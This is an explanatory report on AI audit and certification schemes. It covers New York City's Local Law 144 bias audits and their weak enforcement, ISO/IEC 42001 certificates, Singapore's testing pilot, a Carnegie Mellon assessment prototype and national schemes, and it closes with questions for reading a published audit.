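Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

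For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects or scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

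Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit is therefore a disclosure rather than a certificate, but it is arranged like certification, with a yearly check by an outside assessor hired by the organisation that wants to use the result.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a job-seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

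| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets these conditions.

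An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

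A scheme owner can avoid this problem by defining the scheme's scope in terms an outsider can check. For example, a scope of "any software that scores or ranks applicants" would be easier to enforce than one that depends on how much weight a manager gives the score.

### What the New York audits found

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers may prefer the risk of a city fine to publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court.

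For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year gathering a larger set of 116 audits, which 31 organisations had posted by November 2024. The results look less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier figure, which counts individual ratios, because one audit contains many. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

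The auditors found disparities, but much of the data behind the audits was poor. The law lets an auditor use test data if the employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and those scores can't be used to measure how the tool treats real people.

Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selects *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

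*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and another 25 applicants did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could be as low as 32% (40 of 125), if all 25 are women and the tool rejected them, or as high as 52% (65 of 125), if all 25 are women and the tool selected them. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04.

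In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's guidance appears to merge different jobs into one calculation. Merging jobs can hide bias completely. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for an engineering job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for an office job. In each job, one sex is selected at 0.6 times the rate of the other. In the merged data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio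 is 1.

Very little is known about whether employers fixed anything. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Another removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not explain why. Comparing one year's audit with the next could show whether a tool had improved, but Gerchick and colleagues found the next year's audit in only 13 of the 25 cases where they had one from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether the tool had changed. Nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer or less fair.

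### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

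The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaints rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls went astray. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits.)

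None of the 17 possible violations has been proven. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover companies that published none. But it is good evidence that a public authority can overlook faults in published audits.

The department had some excuse. In June 2025 its then-commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints, but that is weak evidence of compliance if most callers reach the wrong agency.

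After the Comptroller's review, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, get technical help from the city's technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone that its audit is faulty.

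In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still used the heading "Enforcement Gaps" for its summary of the New York law. The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and customer service. The department is now better equipped to check bias audits, but it has to divide its attention between them and those other subjects.

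### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Some of the largest AI companies have certificates for how they manage AI. Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. These announcements show that large companies will seek certification when customers may ask for it.

The auditor reports to the company it audits, which has no duty to publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see how many nonconformities the auditor recorded or whether the company corrected them. A company that fails the audit or abandons certification has no reason to announce it. A large customer can ask for the latest audit report and the list of corrections before it signs a contract.

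Certificates for AI systems themselves, such as those under Austria's TRUSTED AI scheme, have an even thinner public record.

### Singapore's pilot and insurance for AI agents

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications in their real setting instead of ranking the underlying models.

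The work produced four lessons. Testers should first decide which failures matter for the particular use. They should expect to build their own test data, because existing data rarely fit. They should examine the steps inside an application, such as which documents it retrieves, as well as its final answer. They can use AI models to judge the answers, but people have to check those judgments.

All four would be useful to a laboratory testing the bank's assistant. However, the participants were volunteers and the pilot issued no certificates, so it shows that companies will let outsiders test their applications, but not that they would accept a public failure. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

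The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links certification to insurance. This could eventually provide evidence on the fourth question, because insurance claims record harm that has happened. If certified agents led to fewer claims than uncertified ones doing similar work, that would be a good sign but not proof, since careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

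### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to design an assessment that covers both how an organisation builds an AI system and how well the system works (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*). PwC, which sells assurance services, and NIST helped pay for the research.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who ordered the system to the communities it affects, and interviews them about every stage of the system's life, starting with whether the organisation needed AI at all. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then uses a grid to grade each topic from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. Finally, the whole system gets one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, a useful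 option that many certification schemes lack.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm. The researchers interviewed four people there and used what they learned to design the grid and improve the questions. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including three who would use the tool.

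The interviews revealed faults that an accuracy test would have missed. The private firm's managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The firm had hardly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but could not find out.

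The researchers also gave a ten-minute presentation of the method to six experts in AI assessment and governance, who mostly found it thorough and easy to learn. One thought it too general, and another considered it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some expected assessors to reach different judgements. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

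This is encouraging evidence that interviews can find problems, but the trial was small and the method's designers ran it themselves. None of the six experts had used it. The researchers also didn't collect the systems' data or performance results, so they left half of the method, the grading of outcomes, largely untested. The tagging tool was already out of use, so nobody could fix it in response to the findings. The researchers suggest assessing a project before the system is built, when faults are easiest to correct.

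### National schemes

Most government rules for AI do not require third-party certification. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies should try to get high-impact AI certified in advance but are not required to. In China, providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must submit a security assessment to the authorities. This is a government review, not certification by an independent assessor.

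The broadest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which rates 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information through August 2026.

| Arrangement | Countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and continuing checks on compliance | More than 40% |
| Recognising each other's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders | Fewer than 30% |
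| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

Many countries can write a standard, but fewer can check whether anyone follows it, and even fewer have a dependable way to learn when a certified system has caused harm.

The survey rates arrangements rather than results, and the two can differ greatly, as they did in New York. A researcher working from public documents in 2024 would have found that New York had a law, an enforcement agency and independent auditors. The survey's indicator on certificates combines three different things, so a country may do well on one and badly on the others. Some contributors have a stake in the subject, including AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, and BSI, which sells certification.

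### How sceptics and supporters read the record

Sceptics think certification is paperwork that changes little, while supporters think better rules could correct the faults in the early schemes. The table shows how much evidence supports each view.

| Scheme | Did firms take part? | Did assessors find faults? | Did firms fix them? | Did outcomes improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Some; nobody knows how many should have | Yes | One reported withdrawing its tools from the city; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
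| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, including large companies | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Singapore's pilot | Yes, 17 volunteers | It produced lessons on testing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Carnegie Mellon | Two organisations | Yes | Not followed up | Not measured |

New York's experience supports much of the sceptics' case. Employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, auditors used poor data, and the city missed faults in published audits. But this experience does not show that certification cannot work for AI, because New York never required a tool to meet a standard. It mainly shows what happens when a law requires an audit without setting a pass mark. The small number of audits also does not prove widespread evasion, because nobody knows how many employers use tools that the law covers.

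Supporters can reply that even these weak audits revealed differences between racial groups that applicants could not have seen before. They can also point out that most of New York's problems have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits. These changes would make faults easier to find, but there is no evidence yet that employers would correct them, so the supporters' argument that certification makes AI better for its users is still a prediction.

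A scheme owner could test that prediction by copying the pollution experiment in Gujarat. It could randomly assign half of its applicants to stricter assessments, then measure errors or complaints in both groups a year later. A study of 40 banks would be too small to detect a modest improvement, but it could show whether stricter assessors found more faults and whether the banks fixed them.

### How to read a certificate

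The questions below apply to any certificate or published audit. The example is an audit of HireVue's hiring software that the airline JetBlue posted under the New York law. The answers combine Gerchick and colleagues' findings with the law's general rules.

| Question | JetBlue's audit | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the assessment, and who chose and paid them? | DCI Consulting Group; the law makes the employer responsible for hiring an independent auditor | What else has the auditor sold to JetBlue or HireVue? |
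| What exactly did they assess? | HireVue software used in hiring | Which version, for which jobs, and with what cut-off score? |
| What did it have to achieve? | Nothing; the law sets no minimum impact ratio | What ratio would make JetBlue stop using the software? |
| What evidence did the assessor use? | Probably the same analysis that appears in audits posted by Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington | How many of the applicants had applied to JetBlue? |
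| What did the assessment leave out? | The law requires results only for race and sex, and lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data | How many applicants had no recorded race or sex? What about age and disability? |
| Is it still valid? | The law requires an audit from within the past year | Has HireVue or JetBlue changed the software or the cut-off since? |
| Who checks the assessor? | The city, which found one problem in 32 companies' audits where the Comptroller found at least 17 | Has anyone else repeated the calculations? |
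| What happened to the faults? | The law does not require the employer to correct anything | What did JetBlue change after the audit? |

This audit reports selection rates for software that JetBlue uses, but the figures may come largely from other employers, so an applicant cannot tell how the software treats people who apply to JetBlue. An employer considering the same software should therefore ask HireVue for results from similar jobs, and repeat the calculation on its own applicants after the first few months.
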